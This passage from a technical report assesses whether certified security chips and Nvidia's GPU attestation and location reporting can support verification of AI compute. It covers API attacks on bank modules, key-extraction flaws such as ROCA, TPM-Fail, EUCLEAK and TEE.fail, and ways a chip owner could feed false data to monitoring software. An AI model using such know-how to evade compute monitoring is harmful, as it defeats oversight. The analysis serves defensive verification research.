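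The hard part for Courant and Monin was defining the set. At first they counted any harmless value as still harmless after encryption under any key. That definition failed because of CCA's export command, which encrypts the module's keys under an exporter key. An attacker who knows a value and also holds it in the encrypted form that marks an exporter key can have the module's secrets exported under that value and then read them. Courant and Monin had to change the definition even though Youn and colleagues had included the export command only as a distraction, and it played no part in the attack that Courant and Monin wanted to prevent.

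They proved the security of a small model of CCA with a repair that Bond had suggested, which combines keys and types through a one-way function instead of XOR. IBM did not adopt that repair, which would have broken compatibility with older systems, so the proof does not cover IBM's own interface.

### IBM's own fixes

IBM changed CCA in version 2.41 and gave banks three recommendations. In *Automatic Analysis of the Security of XOR-Based Key Management Schemes* (2007), Cortier, Keighren and Steel tested whether these were enough to stop Bond's type-changing attack.

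The first recommendation was to stop sending the transport key in parts and send it encrypted under the receiving module's public key. Nobody could then alter a part. But anyone can encrypt a message under a public key, and IBM's manual gives the format. A search tool called CL-AtSe quickly found the consequence:

1. The attacker imports the real transport key, as intended.
2. He makes up a key k, labels it as an exporter key, encrypts it under the module's public key and imports that too.
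3. He imports the PIN derivation key, as intended.
4. He exports the PIN derivation key under k and decrypts it at home.

IBM conceded that the attack was possible and said it would change the documentation, though it argued that only an insider could carry it out. Cortier and colleagues suggested that no single person should have access to both import commands.

The second recommendation divided the work among five roles. IBM said that the person who generates the key parts could also enter the first part into the receiving module. Cortier and colleagues objected that this person would know the whole transport key and could decrypt the PIN derivation key in transit. The third recommendation set out procedures to stop anyone from modifying the transport key, and CL-AtSe found no attack assuming the procedures were followed.

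CL-AtSe could only check a limited number of command uses, often just three. To cover sequences of any length, Cortier and colleagues proved that an attacker never needs to encrypt something already encrypted if the interface's commands are as simple as CCA's. The restriction that Youn and colleagues had adopted as a guess is therefore safe for this class of interfaces, and it makes the search finite. With 13 basic values, there are 2^13 ways to XOR them together and 2^26 (about 67 million) ways to encrypt one such combination under another.

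A program can then apply every rule until nothing new appears. It is fast because it stores each combination as a binary number with one digit for each basic value. With seven values, for example, it would store a combination of only the third, sixth and seventh as 0010011, or 19. To XOR two combinations, it XORs their numbers. The checks took between 0.23 and 12.1 seconds each. With the corrections in place, any one of IBM's three recommendations was enough to protect the modelled interface.

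One goal of that proof was to show that a customer's PIN stays secret, yet Bond and Zieliński had already extracted PINs from the same version of CCA by using false decimalisation tables. Both results are correct, because Cortier and colleagues left commands that don't produce key material out of their model, including the one that checks a PIN and returns yes or no.

### A proof that needs honest users

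Focardi and Luccio faced a harder problem with PKCS #11, because they wanted to make it safe without removing or changing any command. Their configuration has three kinds of user. Normal users run the organization's everyday applications, and the attacker may control all of them. Key managers create the keys that wrap other keys. The security officer marks those wrapping keys as trusted.

Five rules govern them:

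| Rule | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| An important key is either unextractable or exportable only under a trusted key | Wrap it under a key he controls |
| The security officer trusts only keys that a key manager has made for this purpose | Get his own key marked as trusted |
| A trusted key can wrap and unwrap keys, and never encrypts or decrypts data | Wrap the target key, then decrypt it |
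| A trusted key is itself unextractable | Export the trusted key and bring it back as a decryption key |
| The device generates each trusted key afresh | Import a wrapping key whose value he already knows |

They proved in Tamarin, another automated prover, that normal users can't extract a protected key, for any number of users, keys and sessions. The whole check takes about 90 seconds on a 2018 laptop. To keep the proof manageable, they gave the modelled attacker any extractable key that lacked the protection of the first rule. This makes the modelled attacker stronger than a real one, so the simplification can't make the proof miss an attack.

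The protection depends heavily on the assumption that key managers and the security officer are honest. An attacker with a key manager's account could give a trusted key the *decrypt* attribute, wrap the target key under it and decrypt the result. Focardi and Luccio say that no configuration is secure against someone who controls every account, because the standard's commands are flawed. They would not change the commands, so they had to rely on how some of the users behave.

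The device must also let people use a key without letting them change its attributes. The PKCS #11 standard doesn't provide for this, but Focardi and Luccio found the feature in Amazon's cloud HSM service. It suits a company worried about a hacked web application, since administrators' accounts are easier to isolate. On an AI chip, either the verifier would have to hold the privileged accounts or the chip would have to enforce the five rules itself. The second option seems better because it wouldn't depend on anyone's staff.

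Focardi and Luccio's model has rules for symmetric encryption and wrapping, but none for deriving one key from another. They think it can express all known API attacks, but Clulow's attack on unextractable keys and the key-splitting attack on the Luna both used a derivation command. A device that offers such commands would need a further argument that its interface is secure.

### What the models leave out

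Most of these models assume perfect encryption, so that a person without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Such a model would not reveal Clayton and Bond's attack on the 4758, which depends on guessing 56-bit keys, or the attack on CCA's messages to bank cards, which depends on where eight-byte blocks begin and end. Youn and colleagues excluded both kinds of weakness to concentrate on flaws in the logic of the commands.

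Leaving a detail that looks harmless out of a model can also hide an attack. IBM found an attack on the old CCA that relies on the control vector for data keys being all zeros. The attack isn't possible in a model that represents this vector only as a constant named DATA. Cortier and colleagues knew about the attack and set the value to zero in their final program.

Researchers can sometimes add what the model left out, such as the trick of conjuring keys from random numbers. *Reducing Protocol Analysis with XOR to the XOR-free Case* (2008) notes that an attack IBM found on CCA depends on this trick. *A Formal Theory of Key Conjuring* (Cortier, Delaune and Steel, 2007) added it to the rules and showed that a program can still decide whether interfaces like CCA's key management are secure.

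Leaks through correct answers are harder to include. Analysts use these models to check whether an attacker can obtain a whole secret, so a PIN check that rejects a wrong guess doesn't count as a leak, even though it rules out one PIN. To count such leaks, an analyst would have to check whether the attacker can tell apart two devices that hold different secrets. With a PIN check the attacker always can, because the device must accept one PIN and reject the others. The analyst then has to work out how much each answer reveals and how many questions the device should allow.

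Meters are also difficult to analyse because their state changes. The bank modules stored their keys outside and kept very little state, so Youn and colleagues could treat the attacker's knowledge as a list that only grows. But what a meter will sign depends on events since its last report, and a used licence should not work again. In *Formal verification of the YubiKey and YubiHSM APIs in Maude-NPA*, González-Burgueño, Aparicio and colleagues (2018) list counters and changing memory among the reasons nobody had fully automated the analysis of two fairly small devices, a login token and Yubico's first HSM. They fully automated it with a newer tool. According to Biehl and Künnemann, analysts of these two devices found a design flaw, which Yubico fixed.

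The people who build the model can also make mistakes. Youn and colleagues call modelling "a very human — and thus very fallible — process". If a certificate were based on a proof, the model would therefore need to be public, so that both the chip's owner and the verifier could check it for omissions.

### Requirements in standards

The PCI Security Standards Council, the card companies' security body, publishes a standard for HSMs that addresses the problem more directly than FIPS 140 does. It requires that a module not output a readable PIN or other sensitive data in response to unexpected sequences of commands, unknown commands or wrong parameters. A laboratory has to assess this interface requirement, but it relies on documents and tests, and a tester can try only some of the sequences. Most of the attacks on bank modules also used only ordinary commands that the designers expected people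 to use.

PCI also has rules on *PIN translation*. When a customer uses another bank's cash machine, modules along the way decrypt the PIN and encrypt it again under the next key, and they may change its format. The rules generally forbid changing a format that includes the account number into one that leaves it out, since that would separate the PIN from its account. A rule like this is easy to test and blocks a known type of attack, but it can't do much about a leak that nobody has found yet.

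A *key block* is a package containing a header that states what a key is for and whether anyone may export it, the encrypted key, and a cryptographic check value computed over both. If somebody alters the header or part of the key, the check fails and the module refuses the package. PCI has required banks and payment companies to adopt key blocks in stages since 2019.

This would have stopped several of the attacks on CCA. A programmer could not have joined the left half of one key to the right half of another, because the check value covers the whole key. He also could not have changed a key's type by altering the transport key, because the check would fail under the altered key. Focardi and Luccio report that researchers have also proved a similar scheme for PKCS #11 secure under some assumptions.

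Key blocks don't help if the header permits a dangerous combination of uses, such as letting the same key wrap other keys and decrypt data. As with the YubiHSM 2, someone who knows the key that protects the blocks can also create new ones. Key blocks also have no effect on PIN checks.

Common Criteria requires more evidence about the interface than either PCI or FIPS. The vendor must supply a functional specification that describes the interfaces to the product's security functions, including their purpose, parameters and error messages. Higher assurance levels require more detail, and the highest require formal descriptions. The evaluator must also do a *vulnerability analysis*, which means searching for published flaws, studying the design for new ones and trying to exploit them. The scheme grades the attacker that the product must resist from basic to high, based on factors such as time,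 expertise and equipment.

An evaluator could well find an API attack this way. But what counts as a vulnerability depends on the security target. If the target claims only that the signing key stays secret and that only authorised users can request signatures, a misleading count with a valid signature violates neither claim. Security targets also commonly assume that administrators are trustworthy, much as Focardi and Luccio did.

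To use Common Criteria for AI chips, a government would need a protection profile that states the policy on counts and lists the owner and all their administrators as possible attackers. It could also require a published formal model.

### Outside reviewers and open designs

Data-centre companies share hardware designs through the Open Compute Project, which runs a programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) to review the firmware of devices such as storage drives and network cards. A manufacturer hires a reviewer from an approved list and shows the reviewer its source code. The reviewer then publishes a short signed report that identifies the exact firmware by its cryptographic hash and lists the problems that remain.

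The hash is the most useful part for a remote verifier. If a chip can prove which firmware it is running, the verifier can use the hash to match that firmware to a review. The manufacturer keeps the full findings, which saves several customers from each demanding the source code.

This kind of review is suited to finding coding errors like those in the ProtectServer, and reviewers who read the source might well have found some of them. But they look for mistakes in one version of the code, and their report doesn't rule out a sequence of correct commands that breaks a policy. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the reviewer, so a rival government would want its own reviewer on the list.

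Caliptra is a *root of trust*, a small block inside a larger chip that checks and records the chip's firmware at startup and signs statements about it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began the project, and Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are open source. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each analyse the same files, and either could build a formal model of Caliptra's commands without asking the manufacturer.

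Caliptra's open files don't let a verifier confirm that the finished chip matches them, since the manufacturer builds Caliptra into its own design. Some of the measurements that Caliptra signs also come from firmware elsewhere on the chip, and Caliptra can't check whether they are true. An operation count would also reach Caliptra through firmware unless the designers connected the meter to it directly.

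### The case for a small command set

A defender of certification could fairly reply that CCA and PKCS #11 are unusually bad examples, because both are large and must stay compatible with older products. A chip that reports compute might need only five commands, for instance to identify itself, open a job, close it, sign a report and update its firmware. Cortier and colleagues checked eight CCA commands in seconds, and Miniboot shows that a manufacturer can prove a small interface secure as part of a real certification.

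This reply is largely right, and it also answers much of the worry about new commands. A new command reopens the question of whether the interface is secure, as the designer of the Visa module learned, but an automated proof is easy to rerun. Courant and Monin report that when they changed their model, they could see from Coq which parts of the proof still worked and which needed repair. A certification scheme could require a new proof with every firmware release, and the chip could reject any release without one.

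This works only if the five commands are the whole interface. A debugging port, a factory test mode and a reset that clears the meter all count as part of it. The manufacturer also has to show that the code does what the model describes, which was the laborious part for Miniboot and isn't included in Tamarin's 90 seconds. The proof also assumes that the meter's count is correct. An owner could cheat without breaking any of the model's rules by making the meter miss operations or by reading the signing key out of the silicon.

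## Certified chips that failed below the interface

Tens of millions of devices used a faulty key-generation library from Infineon, a German chipmaker. The chips kept their private keys inside, but outsiders could calculate those keys from public information, so even a flawless command set would not have protected the devices. Accredited laboratories had examined chips with this library and missed the fault. Researchers later found leaks in other certified chips, and in 2025 a team used cheap equipment to take keys from the server processors that cloud companies use to protect AI workloads.

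### ROCA: private keys from public ones

RSA is a common method for digital signatures. A device generates two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can split N back into p and q can sign as the device. If the primes are random and N is 2,048 bits long, no known method comes close to splitting it.

In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that Infineon's library did not choose its primes randomly enough. They all had the form

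p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), depending on the key's length. M is public, so only k and a are secret. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

A small example shows how this makes the keys recognizable. Let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. But 65537 leaves the remainder 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders (17, 79, 83 and so on), so primes of this form never leave the other 36. Neither does N, because multiplying two powers of 17 gives another power of 17. The test checks whether N leaves one of those 12 remainders. With M = 210, about a quarter of ordinary keys would pass by chance. For a 512-bit key with the library's real M, the chance is about 1 in 2^154, and the test takes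 microseconds.

An attacker finds the primes by guessing part of the structure and calculating the rest with Coppersmith's method. Nemec and colleagues made the number of guesses manageable by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it.

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
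| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |

Factoring a key takes half of each figure on average, and an attacker can divide the work among many computers. The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys, factored the 24 easiest and extrapolated, so the 2,048-bit row is an estimate.

If 100,000 AI chips had used this library, each with its own 2,048-bit key, forging reports from all of them would cost about $2 billion on average at these prices. With 1,024-bit keys, it would cost less than $4 million.

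The library was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and in devices certified under Common Criteria at evaluation assurance level (EAL) 5+, on a scale from 1 to 7. The flaw dated from 2012 at the latest, so it went unnoticed for at least five years. Nemec and colleagues estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, and Dark Reading's *Factorization Bug Exposes Millions of Crypto Keys to ROCA Exploit* reported that researchers had confirmed 760,000 vulnerable keys.

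Estonia publishes its citizens' keys, so the team could check a random sample of 130,152 citizens. They found 71,417 vulnerable keys. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, and that officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

The team also tested 41 laptops with a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a chip that stores keys and signs statements about the software a computer has started. Ten had vulnerable TPMs. An attacker who factors a TPM's attestation key can forge these statements without touching the computer or sending it a command. To forge an AI chip's statements in this way, an attacker would need only the chip's public key, which the verifier must have anyway.

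Testing the chip's random number generator would not have exposed the flaw, because the generator worked properly and the library misused its output. But a laboratory could have found it by studying a large number of finished keys, as Nemec and colleagues did without access to the library's code. They note that in 2013 another team had already recovered 265 private keys from Taiwan's national identity cards by analysing public keys in bulk.

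Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and the public in October. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates or guidance, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the researchers' own page. But on many smartcards the library is in read-only memory, which nobody can update. Users of these cards could generate a key elsewhere and import it. This is reasonable for someone who signs email, but the owner of an AI chip who imported its signing key would know the key and could forge reports.

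### TPM-Fail: keys from the time a signature takes

Many newer devices sign with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the device picks a fresh secret number k, called a *nonce*, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, n is a public constant, and r and s make up the signature. Only k and d are secret, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate d. Knowing a few bits of k for each of several dozen signatures is also enough.

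*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reported that a TPM from STMicroelectronics signed faster when the signature's secret nonce began with zero bits. About one nonce in 256 begins with eight zero bits. The team timed 40,000 signatures, which took about 80 minutes, and calculated the private key from the 35 fastest. They needed administrator access to the computer but did not have to open the chip.

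Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware on a small processor in the company's chipsets, had a similar leak. The team recovered a key from it after about 1,300 signatures. They also recovered the key of a server that used this TPM by timing 45,000 connections from another computer on the same local network.

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified to Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2. Its Common Criteria protection profile required resistance to timing attacks, so the laboratory was supposed to look for this type of leak. The researchers conclude on their website that certification "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for" (quoted in inks' *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks*, 2019).

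The attacker sends only ordinary signing commands, much as in an API attack, but learns the key from how long the answers take. The formal models of bank modules and PKCS #11 do not include timing, so a proof based on them would not have revealed the leak. An AI chip's owner would also have the administrator access that the most precise measurements require.

Moghimi and colleagues say that hundreds of thousands of computers contain TPMs vulnerable to this class of attack. They reported the problem to STMicroelectronics in May 2019 and confirmed in September that an updated chip resisted the attack. Intel issued a firmware update in November, nine months after hearing from them.

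The team tested TPMs from four manufacturers, and only Nuvoton's took the same time regardless of the nonce. Infineon's timing varied with the nonce, but the team saw no way to exploit this.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years of evaluations

Five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described an exploitable leak in Infineon's ECDSA code. To sign, a chip must calculate k⁻¹, and Infineon's code did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depends on the numbers involved. Roche held a probe near the chip and recovered those durations from its electromagnetic signals. Infineon had tried to hide k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short. Nobody seems to have established whether this leak caused the variation that Moghimi and colleagues noticed.

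The attack requires a few minutes of physical access and, in Roche's tests, about a day of computing afterwards. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. He used a more expensive oscilloscope on one device but was confident the cheaper one would have worked.

According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable code passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The vulnerability analysis was at the second-highest of five levels for TPMs and at the highest for the other chips. Evaluators were therefore expected to consider physical measurement.

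The M7892 B11 chip model links this case to ROCA. Its 2015 certification report covers the RSA library version in which Nemec and colleagues thought the faulty key generation probably began. The BSI, Germany's information security agency, certified the model again in 2020, at EAL6+, with version 1.02.013 of Infineon's elliptic-curve library. Roche carried out his complete attack on a card with that chip and library version. ROCA had given evaluators good reason to examine Infineon's cryptographic code more closely, yet they missed the second flaw.

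Roche demonstrated the complete attack on two products, the card and a YubiKey 5Ci login token. He found signs of the same leak in two newer Infineon chips and suspects it affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets also contain Infineon chips, but he did not test those products, so the number of vulnerable devices is uncertain.

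GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a public vulnerability record, also lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2 as affected. The YubiHSM 2 handles wrapped keys much more safely than PKCS #11 does, but this would not have protected its ECDSA keys from someone with a probe.

According to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, Yubico stressed in its advisory that an attacker needs physical access and specialised hardware. This is reassuring for someone who keeps a login token on a keyring, but an AI chip's owner has physical access for years. Other activity on a large AI chip might make the signals harder to measure, though a verifier would want this tested before relying on it.

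Infineon had a working fix by July 2024. Roche wrote in September that, as far as he knew, the corrected library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so only the vulnerable version was certified. Most chips already in use could not receive the fix.

### TEE.fail: attestation keys from server memory

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia aim to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs (the chips that do most AI training).

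In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments by using a device that reads the traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

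In some cases, the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, so a verifier who required the latest updates would still have accepted them. The team also used extracted keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, and SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could then run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Those workloads would still pass attestation, so the verifier would receive a valid signature even though the environment was unprotected.

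Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both consider physical attacks of this kind to be outside their *threat model*, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist.

This is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer mainly worries about malicious software and other customers, and the cloud company physically secures its buildings and has a reputation to protect. But for compute verification, this threat model leaves out the most important attacker, the chips' owner.

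The IBM 4758 kept its working memory inside the tamper-sensing membrane. In an ordinary server, the memory modules are outside the processor, in sockets that a technician can reach. Intel or AMD could encrypt memory traffic more strongly, or a manufacturer could seal the whole server if it found a way to cool it.

Vendors can't dismiss every attack on their processors as physical. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated AMD's integrity protection using software alone, and two 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX environment. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor. The weakness let an attacker load malicious microcode.

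### Incentives and the certifiers' defence

Under Common Criteria, the vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that finds too many problems may lose customers to a more lenient competitor, although a national agency such as the BSI supervises the work and issues the certificate. The laboratory's full technical report usually stays confidential, so a buyer can't judge how thorough the evaluation was.

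Nemec and colleagues add that the scheme rewards secrecy. Evaluators score how difficult an attack would be, and a product scores better if its design is hard to obtain. The team argues that this delays the discovery of flaws, so manufacturers sell more of the vulnerable devices in the meantime.

It is less clear that secrecy explains why the laboratories themselves missed the flaws. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied its RSA library without source code even for certification, but Roche says that evaluators have access to the source code. If he is right about the elliptic-curve library, the evaluators had a large advantage over him and still missed the leak.

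Certification also slows repairs. Roche calls the evaluations "tedious and extremely time consuming", and a buyer who may use only certified products must keep the vulnerable version until the repaired one is certified. A treaty that accepted reports only from certified firmware would create the same problem, unless the parties had agreed on how to approve an urgent fix.

Certifiers can reply that evaluations catch many flaws before sale and make the remaining ones harder to exploit. Some evidence supports the second claim. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses, and at one point he gave it up. Ledger's researchers took control of the ProtectServer within a few weeks, though that module had a FIPS certificate too. The attack on the STMicroelectronics TPM needed about 30 times as many signatures as the attack on Intel's, which had been through FIPS 140-2 but not Common Criteria.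 These comparisons are between individual products, so other differences between the products might explain the results.

Roche himself strongly recommends keeping a vulnerable device rather than switching to one without a security chip, which is surely the right advice for someone worried about phishing.

The claim about flaws caught before sale is harder to check because laboratories and vendors have little reason to publish those flaws. Outsiders therefore see mainly the failures. The BSI and its counterparts could help by releasing anonymous counts of the problems that evaluators find and vendors fix. Even good figures would not settle the question for compute verification, because a government that wanted to falsify its reports could pay for many projects like Roche's and would have no reason to publish the results.

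### Three ways a certified device can fail

The failures differ in what a careful buyer could have known beforehand.

| Type of failure | Examples | What the buyer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the certification boundary | CCA on the IBM 4758 | The evaluators did not examine the banking software |
| Outside the threat model | TEE.fail | The vendors do not promise to resist physical attacks |
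| Inside both, but missed | ROCA, TPM-Fail, EUCLEAK | Nothing in the certificate would have warned them |

If the boundary is too narrow, a verifier can require the laboratory to examine the meter, the reporting software and the connection between them. If the threat model leaves out the owner, the verifier can require a security target that includes an owner with unlimited physical access. Both requirements would be expensive, and perhaps no current AI chip could meet them, but the verifier would at least know what to ask for.

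Missed flaws are harder to plan for because nobody knows where they are. Nemec and colleagues suggest using two or more independent implementations, so that a single mistake does not expose the key. An AI chip could have two security blocks from rival suppliers, one American and one Chinese, and the verifier could accept a count only if both blocks had signed it. If each block had a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 percent.

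The real chance would probably be higher, because designers tend to make similar mistakes. Intel, STMicroelectronics and Infineon all produced ECDSA code whose timing depended on the secret nonce. Two signatures also wouldn't help if both blocks received the same false count from the meter.

The verifier would therefore also need a plan for when a researcher publishes a flaw in chips already in use. Estonia could block its vulnerable cards and give people new certificates, but a verifier that blocked the keys of 100,000 AI chips would stop receiving usable reports from the data centre it was monitoring. The parties would have to agree in advance on what other evidence the owner must provide until the chips get new keys or are replaced.

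## Attestation and location reporting on Nvidia's AI chips

Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs already sign statements about their identity and firmware. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some foreign customers to run software that reports where their GPUs are. These are probably the closest mechanisms now in use to the hardware reporting that O'Gara and colleagues propose. But Nvidia first offered the software to help customers look after their own machines, and customers using it for that purpose have no reason to falsify its reports.

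### How a GPU proves what it is

Attestation on an Nvidia GPU resembles the 4758's outbound authentication. Each GPU holds a private key, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and uses the key to sign a statement about its firmware. The announcement by Nvidia of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, and the data fields in Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* show how a check works:

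1. Nvidia's service supplies a *nonce*, a fresh number for this check only, so that the owner cannot submit an old report. Unlike the nonce in an ECDSA signature, this one need not be secret.
2. The GPU produces *measurements*, which are digests of its firmware and configuration. Any change to the firmware changes its digest.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its private key.
4. Software on the host computer sends the result to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
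5. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU was running approved firmware at the time of the check, provided the GPU's private key is still secret. The returned claims cover the hardware model, firmware version, certificates, nonce, signature and any measurement that failed to match. They do not cover what the GPU was training, how many operations it had performed or which other GPUs it was working with.

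Fleet Intelligence runs the check once a day or on request. A GPU performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations between daily checks, assuming 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the round figure used earlier for a single chip. The GPU would pass every check whether those operations belonged to a declared training run or a secret one.

According to Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, Fleet Intelligence attests only machines that are not in *confidential-computing mode*, in which a GPU works inside a trusted execution environment. The owner's operating system and driver therefore control the GPU as usual. The claims have no field for the mode. They include the GPU's firmware version but not the driver version, which Nvidia lists in a separate part of the record.

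A verifier should also read the details behind the summary result. In Nvidia's sample record, the integrity check has the status "Verified", but the record also shows a failed overall attestation and a nonce mismatch error. The values are placeholders, so they are not evidence of a fault in the live service, but they show that a summary can disagree with the evidence behind it.

Other companies' verifiers may also depend on Nvidia to check its GPUs. Intel's Trust Authority service checks attestations from Intel's own processors but forwards evidence from an Nvidia GPU to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. An inspector who distrusts Nvidia therefore can't use Intel's service as an independent check on the GPU.

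### What a certificate would have to cover

The value of a pass depends on how well the GPU protects its key, which a certification laboratory can help assess. Neither Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence nor its installation instructions mention a FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate. Nvidia may still hold certificates for some of the components, in which case a buyer would have to find out what the certification boundary includes.

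The information a verifier receives about a GPU depends on four components: the part of the chip that holds the key, the firmware that takes the measurements, the software on the host computer, and Nvidia's own service. A certificate for the chip could cover the key and perhaps the measuring firmware, but not the host software, which the owner controls, or the service, which Nvidia runs. This is a serious gap for location reporting, because the location is not among the claims that come from the GPU's signed evidence.

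### Who installs Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as an optional tool that customers would install themselves to track power use, temperature and faults. It added that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

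The service has since become less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region must enrol if they want to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. Under the announcement of 30 November, Nvidia will also require certain "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out computing power for AI, to use the service in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

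Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is a useful trial of whether the software works at scale, but it covers only about as many chips as one developer uses to train a single leading model in an example from O'Gara and colleagues.

The operator of the machines installs Nvidia's reporting program, called the agent, and runs it with administrator rights. Nvidia's *Usage* gives the commands for enrolling, stopping and unenrolling the agent, which sends nothing more once it is unenrolled. Except for the attestation evidence, information about the GPU reaches the agent through the GPU's driver and then Nvidia's monitoring software, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. All of these programs run on the operator's computer, and the operator can set the network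 address at which the agent looks for the monitoring software.

This design suits a company that wants to know which of its GPUs are overheating. Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so owners can check what information it sends out, which partly addresses their half of the trust problem. But an owner who wanted to cheat could alter the agent or feed it invented data. The GPU's attestation alone would not expose this, because it covers the GPU's firmware and not the agent.

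### What the hardware signs, and what Nvidia signs

In Fleet Intelligence, the GPU signs its attestation evidence, and Nvidia's service signs the *inventory report*, a spreadsheet of an operator's machines that the operator can download and give to an auditor.

| Statement | Whose signature supports it | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine GPU running this firmware | The GPU's, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | That Nvidia's service accepted the evidence |
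| The machine is in this city | Nvidia's, on the inventory report | That Nvidia's service produced the report |
| The GPU was this busy and used this much power | Nvidia describes no signature by the GPU | Only what the operator's software sent |

Fleet Intelligence also accepts Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. In an all-Hopper data centre, the service therefore has no signed statement from any GPU and must rely on unverified reports from the operator's software. This gap matters for detecting smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The chips were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, all from generations that Fleet Intelligence can't attest.

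Anyone with Nvidia's public key can check a signed inventory report. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the report and that nobody has altered it since. Nvidia claims no more than this. If an operator's software sent false information, Nvidia would sign it, and the check would still succeed.

The report may also be incomplete, because an operator can restrict it to machines with a particular tag or in a particular group. A report that leaves out some of his GPUs still has a valid signature. An auditor with Nvidia's sales records could spot the shortfall. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* explains that each entry also records when the operator enrolled and removed a machine, which helps the auditor. But Nvidia does not publish its report signatures in a public log, so an auditor can't use one to check whether the operator obtained and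 withheld a fuller report.

The operator largely decides who sees this data. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the operator creates the access keys in its own organisation's account, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data.

The data most relevant to compute verification have the weakest support. The agent collects each GPU's utilisation, power draw and network activity. A verifier who could trust these figures could use them to estimate roughly how much training a data centre had done, but they reach Nvidia through the owner's software. The service keeps the data for a year by default, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a settings page where the customer chooses the retention period.

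### Timing a signal

Each machine's record has fields for a city, a country and a pair of coordinates, but Nvidia doesn't explain in its lists of fields how the service fills them in. The record also has a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, state or country, but the operator assigns it by hand. The best available clue to how the service might locate chips came from Reuters in December 2025. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official says the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said whether the audits will work this way.

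Delay can limit how far away a chip is because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so

distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150 × t kilometres

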